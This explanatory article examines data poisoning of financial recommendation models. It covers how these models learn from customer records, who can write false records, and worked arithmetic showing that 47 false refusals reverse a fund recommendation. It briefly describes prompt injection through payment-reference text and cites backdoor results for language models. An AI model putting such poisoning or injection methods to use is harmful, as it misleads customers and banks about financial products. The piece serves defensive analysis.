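# Data poisoning of financial recommendation models through contradictory records

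## How a financial recommendation model learns from customer records

A financial recommendation model is a computer program that selects financial products for a customer, or for the bank employee who advises that customer. Banks, brokers and advice apps use these models to suggest funds, shares, bonds, credit cards and loans. The models use records, which are stored entries about a customer, such as a transaction, a profile field or a response to an earlier offer. Most models combine these records with market data such as daily prices. A training procedure works out from past records which products to recommend to customers with a certain history, without anyone writing rules for this. Someone who can falsify those records can therefore change the recommendations.

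Banks rarely publish customer data, so much of the research relies on one public dataset, *FAR-Trans* (Sanz-Cruzado, Droukas and McCreadie, 2024). It contains 388,049 purchases and sales by 29,090 customers of a large European financial institution from January 2018 to November 2022. Each entry records the customer, the asset, the date, whether it was a purchase or a sale, the number of shares, the amount of money and the channel used. The dataset also includes a risk profile for each customer, normally based on a 25-question questionnaire. For 7,141 customers who had not filled it in, an automated procedure estimated the profile from other data, such as a salary estimate, so a profile may be a guess even before anyone tampers with it. More than half of the customers made three transactions or fewer in almost five years.

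### Features, labels and log loss

Features are the facts a model predicts from, and the label is the outcome it learns to predict. *Beyond Churn* (Chopra, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at the Royal Bank of Canada to predict which customers will move money elsewhere. At the end of each month, the system computes 346 features per customer, including balances, income, number of products held, changes over the last three months and interest rates. The label is 1 if the customer sends money to an outside institution within the next 90 days and 0 if not. A model that recommends products can use the same design, with a label that records whether the customer accepts an offer.

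Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. The usual measure of misfit is log loss. If the model gave a probability p that a customer would accept, the loss is −log p when the customer accepted and −log(1 − p) when the customer declined. With p = 0.7, the loss is 0.36 for an acceptance and 1.20 for a refusal. Confident mistakes produce larger losses, such as 4.6 for a refusal when p = 0.99.

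Suppose ten customers have the same features and seven of them accepted. Predicting 0.5 for all ten gives an average log loss of 0.69, predicting 0.9 gives 0.76, and predicting 0.7 gives 0.61, the lowest possible. Minimising log loss therefore moves the predicted probability towards the share of acceptances in the data, whatever produced that share.

Real customers rarely match on all 346 features, so the model has to pool similar customers. Chopra and colleagues use XGBoost, software that builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier trees, and converts their summed output into a probability. They also give customers with larger balances more weight in the loss. The weights range from 0.133 to 2.146, so the heaviest record counts about sixteen times as much as the lightest.

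### Collaborative filtering

A recommender can also learn without customer profiles, using only records of who bought what. Collaborative filtering does this by recommending to a customer what others with similar histories chose. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues convert their transaction data into a table with a row for each customer and a column for each asset. They enter 1 if the customer has ever bought the asset and 0 otherwise. A 0 is ambiguous because the customer may have rejected the asset or may never have heard of it.

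Matrix factorisation compresses this table by assigning every customer and every product a short list of numbers, called a vector. It scores a pair by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding the results. For a customer with the vector (1.2, 0.3), a share fund at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.96 + 0.03 = 0.99 and a bond fund at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.12 + 0.27 = 0.39, so the share fund ranks higher. Training starts from random numbers, compares the scores with the ones and zeros in the table, and adjusts both sets of vectors to shrink the difference, usually with a penalty on large values to keep the model from memorising the table. No one chooses what each position means, though one may end up resembling an appetite for risk. A fund's vector depends on everybody who bought it, so one customer's purchases affect other customers' scores.

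### Why finance needs two measures of success

Predicting what people will choose is mostly enough for a film recommender. But an investor can choose badly, and a model that predicts that choice perfectly will recommend a poor investment. Researchers therefore report both how accurately a model predicts customers' choices and how well the investments it recommends perform.

Ranking quality is usually measured by normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). Each recommended product that the customer later bought scores 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 at the top of the list, 0.63 in second place and 0.5 in third. nDCG is the total score divided by the highest total possible under any ordering, so it lies between 0 and 1. If a customer bought a single product and the model had placed it third, nDCG is 0.5. The other figure is the return from investing equally in each recommended product.

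Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues tested eleven methods at 61 dates spaced two weeks apart, looking six months ahead each time and scoring the top ten recommendations. A selection of their results:

| Method | Learns from | nDCG@10 | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | purchases | 0.340 | 0.04% |
| Popularity | purchases | 0.271 | 0.06% |
| Matrix factorisation | purchases | 0.178 | 0.38% |
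| Nearest neighbours | purchases | 0.160 | 1.19% |
| Random forest | prices | 0.024 | 2.59% |
| All assets in equal parts | – | – | 0.79% |

LightGCN is a collaborative filter that passes information along the network of customers and the assets they bought. It predicted purchases best, but its recommendations earned almost nothing. The random forest, which averages many decision trees trained on price histories, made the recommendations that earned the most, but it was barely better than chance at predicting what customers wanted. Matrix factorisation performed worse than a list of the most bought assets, probably because twelve assets account for more than half of all transactions.

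### Two current designs

Unno, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expert-Following Strategies in Financial Asset Recommendation*, try to get both qualities by copying successful customers. Their method computes each investor's past return and keeps the top 5, 10, 15 or 20% as experts. For each asset, it multiplies each expert's return by the number of times that expert bought the asset, then adds up the results to get the asset's score. An expert with a 40% return who bought a fund twice contributes 0.8 to its score, and one with a 10% return who bought it five times contributes 0.5. An asset's score is the same for every customer. The method needs no training in the usual sense, but all its recommendations depend on the transaction records of a small group.

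On FAR-Trans, following the top 5% gave an average six-month return of 24.6% and an nDCG of 0.176, compared with 10.0% and 0.201 for popularity and 8.0% and 0.007 for holding everything in equal parts. The comparison somewhat favours the top 5%, since Unno and colleagues assume that trading is free and their ten test runs each span 50 of the same 61 dates. The runs therefore overlap heavily, and the significance tests treat them as more independent than they are. Returns from following the top 5% were also more volatile, with a Sharpe ratio (return divided by its volatility) of 1.19, compared with 3.33 for the equal holding.

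*One Basket, Many Experts* (November 2026) also ranks experts by their recent returns, then reorders the list using the correlations between the assets' returns. Because relevance and performance conflict, its method gives up an adjustable amount of relevance for a better portfolio.

In *Aligning Language Models with Investor and Market Behavior for Financial Recommendations*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025) describe a very different system called FLARKO. It rewrites a customer's transactions as a graph of short statements (this transaction is a sale, it involves that security) and does the same for ten-week summaries of asset prices. It then puts both graphs as text into the prompt of a language model, which recommends three assets for the next six months. Spadea and Seneviratne fine-tune the model beforehand on sample answers, each labeled desirable or undesirable. An asset counts as desirable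 only if the customer bought it within the following 180 days and its return over those 180 days was positive. The label therefore combines the two measures of success and depends on customer records as well as prices.

Spadea and Seneviratne's results do not clearly support their conclusion that transactions and prices together work best. On their main measure, the hit rate for assets both bought and profitable, the combined input did not come first at any of the four model sizes. The highest score, 0.37, came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model with neither graph in its prompt, and the same model scored 0.05 with both. They suggest that the smaller models handle long inputs badly and that fine-tuning had already taught them general patterns. FLARKO did beat the older recommenders on this measure, but the comparison used the FLARKO configurations with the best test scores. The high score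 without either graph means that records affect FLARKO through the parameters set by fine-tuning as well as through the prompt.

### One record, from entry to retraining

When a customer buys into a bond fund through a phone app, the app records the customer's identifier, the fund, the date and the amount. Software or staff then check for entries that are incomplete or cannot be right. Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues deleted transactions that had no customer attached. Where a customer had sold more shares than the data showed them buying, the researchers assumed an earlier purchase was missing and added one on the earliest date with a price. This is sensible, but it means the model learns from some purchases that were inferred rather than recorded.

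Checks like these test whether entries are consistent, but consistent entries can still be false. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) separate three tasks in *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs*, a survey led from the fund manager Vanguard: verifying a claim against evidence, deciding whether two entries concern the same entity, and accepting a change to the shared store. They note that a figure copied accurately from a company filing can still disagree with the components it is supposed to sum.

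Data-handling errors can corrupt a model's training data even when no attacker is involved. *RecSys Factory* (Ao, Fang and Xu, 2026) describes a model at the Chinese technology company Tencent that uses nine data sources to score users on how likely they are to buy a type of fund. A check before the first training run found one table under the wrong database name, a profile table with no data for the required date, and a payment table whose January section was empty. In all three cases, training would have finished without an error message but used corrupted features or labels. In another Tencent product, a recommendation slot inside a telecom payment service, a faulty table join had copied training rows two or three times over, and the team discovered this only after a whole modelling cycle.

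Once admitted, the purchase goes into the feature store, a database of computed features used for both training and prediction. The customer's count of recent purchases rises by one, and the share of bonds in the portfolio goes up. At the next prediction, the model computes a new probability from these new features, though its parameters haven't changed.

The same purchase later becomes a label. Under a 90-day rule like the one at the Royal Bank of Canada, a purchase on 3 March falls within the window of the snapshots taken at the end of December, January and February. If the model is learning to predict fund purchases, this one entry sets the label to 1 in three rows of training data.

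How soon a record has these effects depends on how the operator updates the model. With periodic retraining, the parameters stay fixed between runs. Tencent retrains its fund model monthly. Continuous updating takes in new records within seconds or minutes. The *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes a social recommendation service, outside finance, that combines the two methods. Engineers retrain the model daily, and the system aims to refresh its stored state for each user within two seconds in 90% of cases. A design like FLARKO reads the history at every query, so a new record can change the next answer without retraining. The record may also change the parameters if someone later fine-tunes the model on it.

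### Calibration, and why probabilities matter as well as rankings

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, customers should accept about 70% of the offers to which it gives a 70% chance of acceptance. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes expected calibration error (ECE) as perhaps the most widely used measure of miscalibration. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines ECE by sorting predictions into bands and finding the gap between the average prediction in each band and the share of cases that came true. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

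Suppose a model scores 100 offers. It gives 60 of them an acceptance probability of 0.20, and 15 of those customers accept, a share of 0.25. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.70, and 20 accept, a share of 0.50. The gaps between predicted and actual acceptance are 0.05 and 0.20. Weighting each gap by its share of the offers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that the result depends on the number of probability bands used. A model with a low ECE can also be uninformative. If 16% of borrowers default, a model that gives every borrower a 16% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between them.

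Conversely, a model can rank borrowers well but give the wrong probabilities. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained XGBoost on loans from the US platform Lending Club and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. Training gave extra weight to defaults, which were rarer than repayments, and this tends to raise predicted risks. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.286. A correction curve fitted after training reduced it to 0.059 without changing the borrowers' ranking. One applicant's predicted risk of default fell from 90% to 61%. Such corrections help some models more than others. On a German credit dataset, *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) reports a 76% cut in ECE for XGBoost but less than 2% for a random forest.

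A lender needs accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking of applicants, because it acts on fixed thresholds. Tiwari's system predicts default at 23% or above and labels a loan high risk from 30%, so if every probability drifts upwards, more applicants reach these thresholds even though their ranking is unchanged. Advisers and their clients may also see the probabilities directly. For example, the investment tool in *From Prediction to Action* (2026) shows the probabilities of buy, hold and sell next to its recommendation.

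Inaccurate probabilities can also change the order of customers when the ranking accounts for money. Chopra and colleagues rank customers by the predicted probability of an outflow times its predicted size. If the model predicts a 30% chance of a $40,000 outflow for one customer and a 60% chance of a $25,000 outflow for another, the products are $12,000 and $15,000, so the second customer ranks first. If the true probabilities are 25% and 35%, the products are $10,000 and $8,750, and the first customer should rank first, even though the model was right that the second was more likely to have an outflow. Chopra and colleagues did not separately study calibration, and they advise reading their probabilities mainly as a ranking of relative risk.

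## What counts as data poisoning, and who can write into the records

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering records that a model will learn from, to change its later outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly defines it as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. NIST treats direct tampering with the model's parameters as a separate attack, model poisoning, which mostly concerns models that several organisations train together by sending updates to a shared server.

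False data in a bank's records counts as poisoning only if someone intended it and a model learns from it. Much of what goes wrong in a bank's data doesn't meet both conditions. The false records may look the same, but the remedies differ. A typing error needs correcting, while a fraud needs an investigation and a search for other records from the same source.

### Error, drift and noise

Honest errors include a clerk entering the wrong income and a faulty program copying rows twice. Drift happens when accurate records become outdated. For example, customers who bought bond funds when interest rates were high stop buying them when rates fall, so last year's records no longer describe what they want.

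Even specialists can find accidental data faults hard to tell apart from an attack. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. One respondent described something "kind of like a poisoning attack", in which a badly configured filter caused a single family of malicious software to become so common in the training data that the new model performed worse than the old one.

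Random noise needs a careful definition because, in machine learning theory, noise can also involve an adversary. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) distinguishes noise from poisoning in two ways. A poisoner chooses which examples to corrupt and has a budget fixed in advance. Under noise, examples become open to corruption at random as the data arrive, and there is no set budget. In random classification noise, each label flips with a fixed probability. In malicious classification noise, the examples are still selected at random, but an adversary then chooses each one's label.

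Suppose a bank made an offer to 1,000 customers, including a group of 100 similar customers of whom 70 accepted. Random noise that flips 5% of labels leaves an expected 68 acceptances recorded in that group. Under malicious noise at the same rate, an adversary controls about five of the group's labels, and setting them all to "declined" lowers the expected number to 66.5. A poisoner who can also choose which 50 records to alter, again 5% of the data, can do far more damage by changing 50 of the group's acceptances to "declined", which leaves 20.

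Diochnos offers the two criteria as a convention and notes that some early work treated poisoning as an extreme case of noise. The criteria fit a bank imperfectly, because a customer can choose what to add to his own history but cannot edit a stranger's, and the number of records he can add depends on how much money and how many accounts he has.

### False inputs and hidden instructions

In prediction-time corruption, false records change the inputs to a prediction but not the model itself. NIST and most researchers call attacks on a finished model's inputs evasion. In a bank, the same false record can corrupt a prediction and later poison the training data. Suppose a false incoming payment makes a customer's income look €3,000 a month higher. That night, the model uses the higher income to make a prediction, and the app offers the customer a premium credit card. At the end of the month,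 the bank adds the payment to the training data and trains the next version of the model on the false income.

The false input affects one customer's recommendations, and deleting the payment ends the effect at the next prediction. The false training row can affect anyone with similar features, and its effect continues after the payment is deleted, until the bank retrains the model without it. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, likewise argues that poisoning can have long-lasting effects because it happens during training, whereas evasion leaves the model intact.

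In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the model later gives an output the attacker chose whenever that pattern appears in an input. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and prediction data. The holder of an ordinary bank account has a little control over both.

Prompt injection is text that a language model follows as an instruction when it should treat the text as data. For example, a payment reference might tell an assistant to recommend a certain fund. The text need not state a false fact about the customer, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, accordingly places prompt injection in the operation stage and data poisoning in the training stage. The same payment reference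 could also be poisoning if its author expects the bank to fine-tune a model on it.

### Four hard cases

Contradiction between records is neither necessary nor sufficient for data poisoning. A customer might decline a bond fund in March and buy it in April, with his income, balances and holdings almost unchanged. His two responses are contradictory records because they pair nearly the same features with opposite labels. But both are accurate and he isn't trying to manipulate the model, so this is not poisoning. *SAGE* describes clean-label attacks, which poison data without contradiction. The attacker changes the features and leaves the original labels alone, so that each poisoned example remains consistent with its label.

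A client might deliberately overstate her risk tolerance so that the app shows her a fund reserved for adventurous investors. This is prediction-time corruption, because she wants to change her own recommendations now. If the bank later trains on her profile and many like it, the model may learn that adventurous investors sell in a panic. She didn't plan that effect, so for training purposes her answers are errors, although unlike random noise they are all biased in the same direction. If a group of clients coordinated their answers to shift the model, it would be poisoning.

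The hardest case to classify is a product issuer that pays real people to buy its fund. The purchases are real and correctly recorded, but it is wrong to infer from them that the customers prefer the fund. If the issuer pays for purchases in order to push the fund up other customers' recommendations, this meets the definition of poisoning, because the issuer is deliberately adding records that the model will learn from. If it offers the same bonus only to win buyers, it is running an ordinary promotion, though the effect on the model is the same. The bank can't distinguish the two in its transaction table, but it can record which purchases earned a bonus and give them less weight in training, which makes the issuer's intent matter less.

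A faulty data feed is an error, however much damage it does. One example is the table join at Tencent that copied training rows two or three times. Such faults are not random noise in Diochnos's sense either, because they tend to affect one source or one period and leave the rest of the data clean. If an intruder at the supplier duplicated the same rows in order to distort the model, that would be poisoning, even though the rows in the bank's database would be identical. Evidence of the attack would have to come from elsewhere, such as the supplier's access logs.

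### Labels, features and whole instances

Zeng and colleagues divide data poisoning by which part of the training data the attacker changes. Label-level poisoning changes the recorded outcomes but not the features. In credit scoring, an attacker might mark past defaults as repaid so that the model learns to approve similar applicants. Their survey also describes a price-forecasting experiment in which the attacker tested each training example as a trade and swapped the buy and sell labels of the least profitable ones.

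Feature-level poisoning changes the inputs slightly and keeps the labels. One method in the survey makes small edits to a fraction of the data so that a clustering program, which sorts unlabelled data into groups, puts items in the wrong groups. The method was tested on images and text, but Zeng and colleagues expect it to work on programs that group customers by risk.

Their other feature-level example does not really belong there, because by NIST's definitions it is an attack on a deployed model. In that study, the attacker alters a few recent natural-gas prices that a linear model uses to forecast later ones. The model feeds each forecast into the next, so a small early change grows over time. But the model itself stays fixed throughout, and the attack would become poisoning only if someone retrained the model on the altered prices.

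Instance-level poisoning adds whole examples, which for a financial recommender could be fake customer profiles with invented histories. Zeng and colleagues report an experiment on a system that recommends cloud services. The attacker generated realistic user interactions to raise chosen services in the rankings and left existing interactions unchanged. The survey suggests that the method would transfer to wealth products, which is plausible, but the experiment used no financial data.

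Zeng and colleagues consider instance-level poisoning the greatest systemic risk, partly because it needs few injected examples. They argue that poisoning at the other two levels requires deeper access to the data before training. That is true for other people's records, but bank customers write labels about themselves every time they accept or decline an offer. The levels are even harder to separate in collaborative filtering, where a purchase turns a 0 into a 1 in the table of customers and assets, and the model both learns from that entry and learns to predict it.

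### What an attacker wants, knows and can spend

A threat model for data poisoning is a set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, budget and write access. Write access is the ability to add records to the data.

Untargeted poisoning makes predictions worse in general. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) includes loss of calibration as well as loss of accuracy, so an attack that leaves a model's rankings unchanged still counts if it makes the probabilities wrong. Targeted poisoning promotes or suppresses a chosen product or decision and can leave average performance almost unchanged, which makes it harder to notice. Its commercial motive is also clearer, because a fund issuer earns fees on every extra sale, while general damage to a bank's model would mainly benefit a rival, an extortionist or someone with a grudge.

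NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system, from white-box attackers, who know everything including the training data, to black-box attackers, who know little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals. A bank's customer is close to black-box, because he sees his own recommendations but doesn't know how the bank turns his transactions into hundreds of features. NIST names finance as a field where knowing these features matters, because institutions compute them before training. An employee or a software supplier may know much more. Researchers study white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case, but the success of these attacks is weak evidence of what an outsider could do.

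The poisoning budget is the number or share of records that the attacker can add or alter. A customer can usually only add records, so any true records that contradict the false ones stay in the data. An employee with access to the database may be able to overwrite those true records.

### Ways into the records

The simplest channel is a customer's own account. Zeng and colleagues observe that attackers in finance often work through legitimate channels, and buying a fund is one. The attacker pays fees and any gap between buying and selling prices on each purchase, and the money stays tied up and exposed to the market until they sell. One account also adds only one customer to the data. Banks monitor accounts for money laundering and market abuse, and this monitoring may flag repeated buying and selling with no apparent purpose, but it is less likely to flag a few odd but affordable purchases.

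An attacker can get around that limit by inventing identities. Each one needs documents, an opening deposit and enough activity to look like a real customer, so the cost rises with every account. The main obstacle is the identity check that banks must carry out on new customers. Zeng and colleagues list known ways to defeat remote checks, including AI-generated faces and synthetic responses to liveness tests, which ask applicants to prove that they are physically present. Even if fake applicants pass, shared devices, addresses or funding sources may link their accounts.

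Incoming transfers let one person write into another person's history. Anyone with the account details can usually send a small payment without the recipient's agreement. The sender loses the money and normally leaves a traceable identity at another bank. These payments can change features such as the number or total of incoming transfers, but they rarely create a label, because the recipient has not accepted or bought anything. Screening payments and excluding those below a minimum amount from the feature calculations reduce the effect further. The free text attached to a transfer matters more when a language model reads it.

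Banks also buy data. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists market prices, credit references and the watchlists used in identity checks as feeds that could carry poisoned data. Breaking into a supplier or bribing its staff is expensive and risky, but one success could send poisoned data to every bank that uses the feed. A bank can compare the feed with a second source, check it for sudden changes and ask where each figure came from. The US Treasury's AI risk framework for financial firms contains about 230 control objectives. Its themes include data quality, data origin and supplier risk, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*.

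Insiders have the most direct access, since employees and contractors may be able to change labels on other people's records. They need little money but risk their jobs and prosecution. Firms usually guard against this by limiting access, logging changes and requiring a second person's approval. The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues includes a real case, though not necessarily from finance. A partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Stalling only delays a model, but sabotaging the labels was untargeted poisoning and required no technical skill.

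### How realistic is the threat?

Researchers who take the threat seriously point to these open channels and to how little some attacks cost. FINOS warns that fraudsters could steadily feed misleading data to credit or trading models that keep learning from new records. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a large web image dataset for about $60. *SAGE* explains that the attacker would buy expired web domains that the dataset still links to. The survey also cites a finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, which suggests that collecting more data does not necessarily dilute an attack.

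These results show that a small share of false data can be enough to poison a model. They are weaker evidence of how hard it is to get false data into a bank's records, because almost anyone can publish a web page, whereas a bank checks who opens an account.

The best support for the sceptical case is a survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Of the respondents, 71.6% said their training data was not accessible and 6.6% said it was public, while 39.5% said outsiders could send queries to their model. The survey also compared practice with the assumptions in 16 earlier papers on poisoning. In 13 of them, the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, and in the other three, even more. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often overstates what attackers can do, and that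 people attack only when the benefit exceeds the cost.

This survey has two limitations when applied to banks. Only 4.8% of respondents, about 13 people, worked for finance or insurance companies. The questionnaire also counted clients, like employees, as insiders rather than third parties, so a bank could truthfully answer that no third party has access to its training data even though its customers add to that data every day.

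The size of the attacker's budget matters a lot. The FAR-Trans dataset has 388,049 transactions, or about 13 per customer. The figures below assume that an attacker only adds transactions and that each fake customer trades as often as the average real one.

| Share of the enlarged dataset | Added transactions | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 43,100 | about 3,200 |
| 1% | about 3,900 | about 290 |
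| 0.01% | about 39 | 3 |

An attacker could easily open three accounts for invented customers at one institution, but getting 290 past its identity checks would take a serious criminal operation, and 3,200 seems far-fetched. A few dozen purchases would be a negligible share of the records for the most popular assets, but they could be a large share for a fund that hardly anyone buys, which is the kind of product an issuer might want to promote. It is unclear whether attacks this small would work against a bank that checks its data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) lists both attackers who control little of the training process and defenders who validate data first as topics for future work.

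Survey estimates of how often poisoning happens vary widely. According to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), 26% of 3,001 security managers in the US and UK said their organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. A seller of compliance software commissioned that survey, which was not specific to finance. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of the 139 respondents said someone had got around their AI systems. When asked to describe what had happened, only five described an attack on machine learning, and only two of those were poisoning. Many of the other answers were vague or concerned ordinary security problems such as data breaches. The 26% figure may therefore include many incidents that were not poisoning.

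Documented incidents are scarce. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and counted 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. *Position* (2024) is a proposal for reporting such incidents. Its examples include bypassed malware detectors and search engine poisoning, but no poisoned financial model.

A news search in December 2026 also found no confirmed poisoning of a bank's model, but it returned other kinds of incident. In *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, Pape (2026) attributes the break-ins to ordinary security failures. In *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*, Pape (2026) reports that an employee uploaded customer data to an unauthorised AI app, and that the bank says it reached the app's supplier before a model could train on the data. That incident leaked data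 from the bank's records, whereas poisoning puts false data into them.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that poisoning of financial models is rare. Banks have little reason to publicise an attack, and a successful one might look like model drift or a bad quarter. FINOS warns that the effects can stay hidden until a major failure. But a criminal who can open hundreds of false accounts has quicker ways to make money than moving a fund up a list of recommendations. The most likely attacker is probably someone with legitimate access and a product to sell.

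## How contradictory records distort a model's probabilities

Contradictory records are records that cannot all be true, or that pair the same features with opposite labels. A bank can screen out some of them automatically. The rest reach the training data, where they change the probabilities the model learns and sometimes the order in which it ranks products.

### Four kinds of contradiction

Data quality researchers have used "contradiction" in several ways. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 types of fault in database tables but does not include contradiction as a separate type. One earlier classification used the word for both broken rules between fields and duplicate entries, and another used it only for duplicates. For a recommendation model, it helps to separate four kinds of contradiction, because a bank can catch some much more easily than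 others.

The simplest kind of contradictory record is an impossible one, such as an account that is older than its holder. A validation rule, which checks each entry automatically, can catch this by comparing the two dates. *Learning Dependency Models for Subset Repair* (2025) describes a general form for such rules called the denial constraint, which specifies a combination of values that must never occur together. According to *Data Cleaning of Data Streams* (2025), a known rule that links the fields of a single record needs no other data, so a bank can apply it as soon as the record arrives. The same paper warns that correct records can break an outdated rule. For example, if a bank starts letting grandparents pass accounts to grandchildren, an account can be older than its holder.

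Two sources can also disagree, as when a customer's profile gives a salary of €30,000 and a credit agency reports €60,000 for the same year. A rule can detect this conflict if the bank has specified that each customer has one salary per year, but it doesn't show which figure is false. Deleting both would also remove the true one, and *Learning Dependency Models for Subset Repair* notes that, in general, removing every conflicting record removes too much. *Data Cleaning of Data Streams* explains that software cleaning a live stream has to treat the first record to arrive as correct, even if later information shows that it was wrong. This helps an attacker whose false record arrives before the true one.

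A customer might describe himself as cautious in January, adventurous in February and cautious again in March, or buy a fund and sell it within a week. Each entry can be true on its date. Bhadauria and colleagues distinguish data errors, where the database doesn't match reality, from error indicators, which are patterns that suggest an error but need someone's judgement. A reversal is at most an error indicator. A rule can flag three profile changes in three months for staff to review, but a bank that deleted all such histories would lose data on many customers who had changed jobs, divorced or panicked in a falling market.

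Finally, records can pair identical features with opposite labels. For example, two customers with the same age, income and holdings receive the same offer, and one accepts while the other declines. No validation rule can pick out a false record here, because both responses are possible and a false refusal looks the same as a real one. If 80% of similar customers accept an offer, one in five genuine records is a refusal.

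Treating records as suspect because they disagree with the model also has a drawback. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George et al., 2025) illustrates this with 100 artificial data points, 10% of them from a rare class, and five mislabeled points in each class. A standard detector flagged ten points, all from the rare class, so it missed the errors in the common class and flagged correct records in the rare one. In a bank, the equivalent of the rare class might be the few young customers who like bonds.

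Impossible records, disagreeing sources and reversed histories mainly corrupt features, but they can also produce opposite labels. If someone falsifies a cautious customer's risk profile to make her appear adventurous, her refusal of an equity fund is still a true label, but the training data now presents it as evidence about adventurous customers, alongside their acceptances.

### How log loss averages opposite labels

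As the earlier example of ten customers showed, log loss favours the share of acceptances in the data, whether or not the labels are true. A short derivation shows why. Suppose n customers with identical features received an offer and a of them accepted. A model that sees only those features must give all n the same probability p. Its total log loss is

−a log p − (n − a) log(1 − p).

The slope of this expression with respect to p is −a/p + (n − a)/(1 − p). It is zero when a(1 − p) = (n − a)p, which simplifies to p = a/n. The slope is negative below that value and positive above it, so a/n, the share of positive labels, gives the lowest loss. If someone adds m refusals with the same features, the prediction with the lowest loss becomes a/(n + m).

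The lowest achievable loss rises when the labels conflict more, but it rises just as much when customers are genuinely harder to predict.

### How 47 false refusals reverse a recommendation

Suppose a bank has offered a bond fund 200 times in one customer segment, and customers accepted 160 of those offers, a share of 0.80. It has also offered an equity fund 200 times in that segment, and customers accepted 130 of those offers, a share of 0.65. The model recommends the bond fund.

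An attacker now adds 47 false refusals of the bond fund. Its predicted probability falls to 160/247 = 0.648, just below the equity fund's 0.65, so the model recommends the equity fund. With 46 false refusals, the probability would have been 0.6504, still above the equity fund's. The bond fund's average log loss is now 0.649, almost the same as the equity fund's 0.647, so one cannot tell from these figures whether a product has been poisoned or is simply less popular.

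The 47 false refusals make up less than 0.25% of a dataset of 20,000 records. The size of the dataset matters little, because the attacker only has to lower the share of accepted offers in one segment. Lowering it from p to q takes n(p/q − 1) false refusals, where n is the number of real offers in that segment. For p = 0.80 and q = 0.65, this is about 23% of the real offers, so smaller segments need fewer false refusals. If the segment had contained 2,000 offers of the bond fund, the attacker would have needed 462.

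The number of false records needed also depends on which fund the attacker writes about. Promoting the equity fund would take 151 false acceptances, since (130 + 151)/(200 + 151) = 0.801. Each new label moves a fund's share in proportion to the distance between the label and the share. A refusal counts as 0, which is 0.80 away from the bond fund's share, whereas an acceptance counts as 1, which is only 0.35 away from the equity fund's. An employee who could overwrite existing labels would need to change only 31 of the bond fund's acceptances to refusals, because each change removes an acceptance as well as adding a refusal. The bond fund would then have 129 acceptances out of 200, or 0.645.

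Training weights that favour large balances, like those in the Royal Bank of Canada model, can further reduce the number of false refusals needed, because the best prediction is then the weighted share of acceptances. If every genuine record had a weight of 1 and every false refusal had that model's maximum weight of 2.146, then 22 false refusals would be enough, but the attacker would need 22 accounts with large balances.

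### Wrong probabilities in the right order

Suppose instead that someone adds 100 false acceptances and 100 false refusals to each fund. The bond fund's probability becomes 260/400 = 0.65 and the equity fund's becomes 230/400 = 0.575. The bond fund still ranks first, but if the bank recommends a fund only when its probability is above 0.70, it recommends neither fund, although 80% of these customers would still accept the bond fund. Adding 50 of each would have been enough, because the bond fund's probability would then be 210/300 = 0.70, which is not above the threshold.

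A balanced set of false labels is half acceptances and half refusals, so it pulls every probability towards 0.5. Here there are as many false labels as real ones, so each probability moves exactly halfway to 0.5. Because both funds move by the same proportion, their order stays the same. If the equity fund had 2,000 real offers, adding 150 false acceptances and 150 false refusals to each fund would reverse the order, giving 310/500 = 0.62 for the bond fund and 1,450/2,300 = 0.63 for the equity fund.

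Contradictory records can therefore damage a model's ranking, so that it puts products in the wrong order, and its calibration, so that its probabilities no longer match what customers do. The table compares both kinds of damage in the two-fund example. The expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated on the assumption that customers still accept 80% of offers for one fund and 65% for the other, and that the bank offers both equally often.

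| Change to the records | Bond fund | Equity fund | Ranked first | Above 0.70 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.65 | Bond | Bond | 0 |
| 47 refusals of the bond fund added | 0.648 | 0.65 | Equity | Neither | 0.076 |
| 100 acceptances and 100 refusals added to each fund | 0.65 | 0.575 | Bond | Neither | 0.113 |
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.74 | 0.62 | Bond | Bond | 0.045 |

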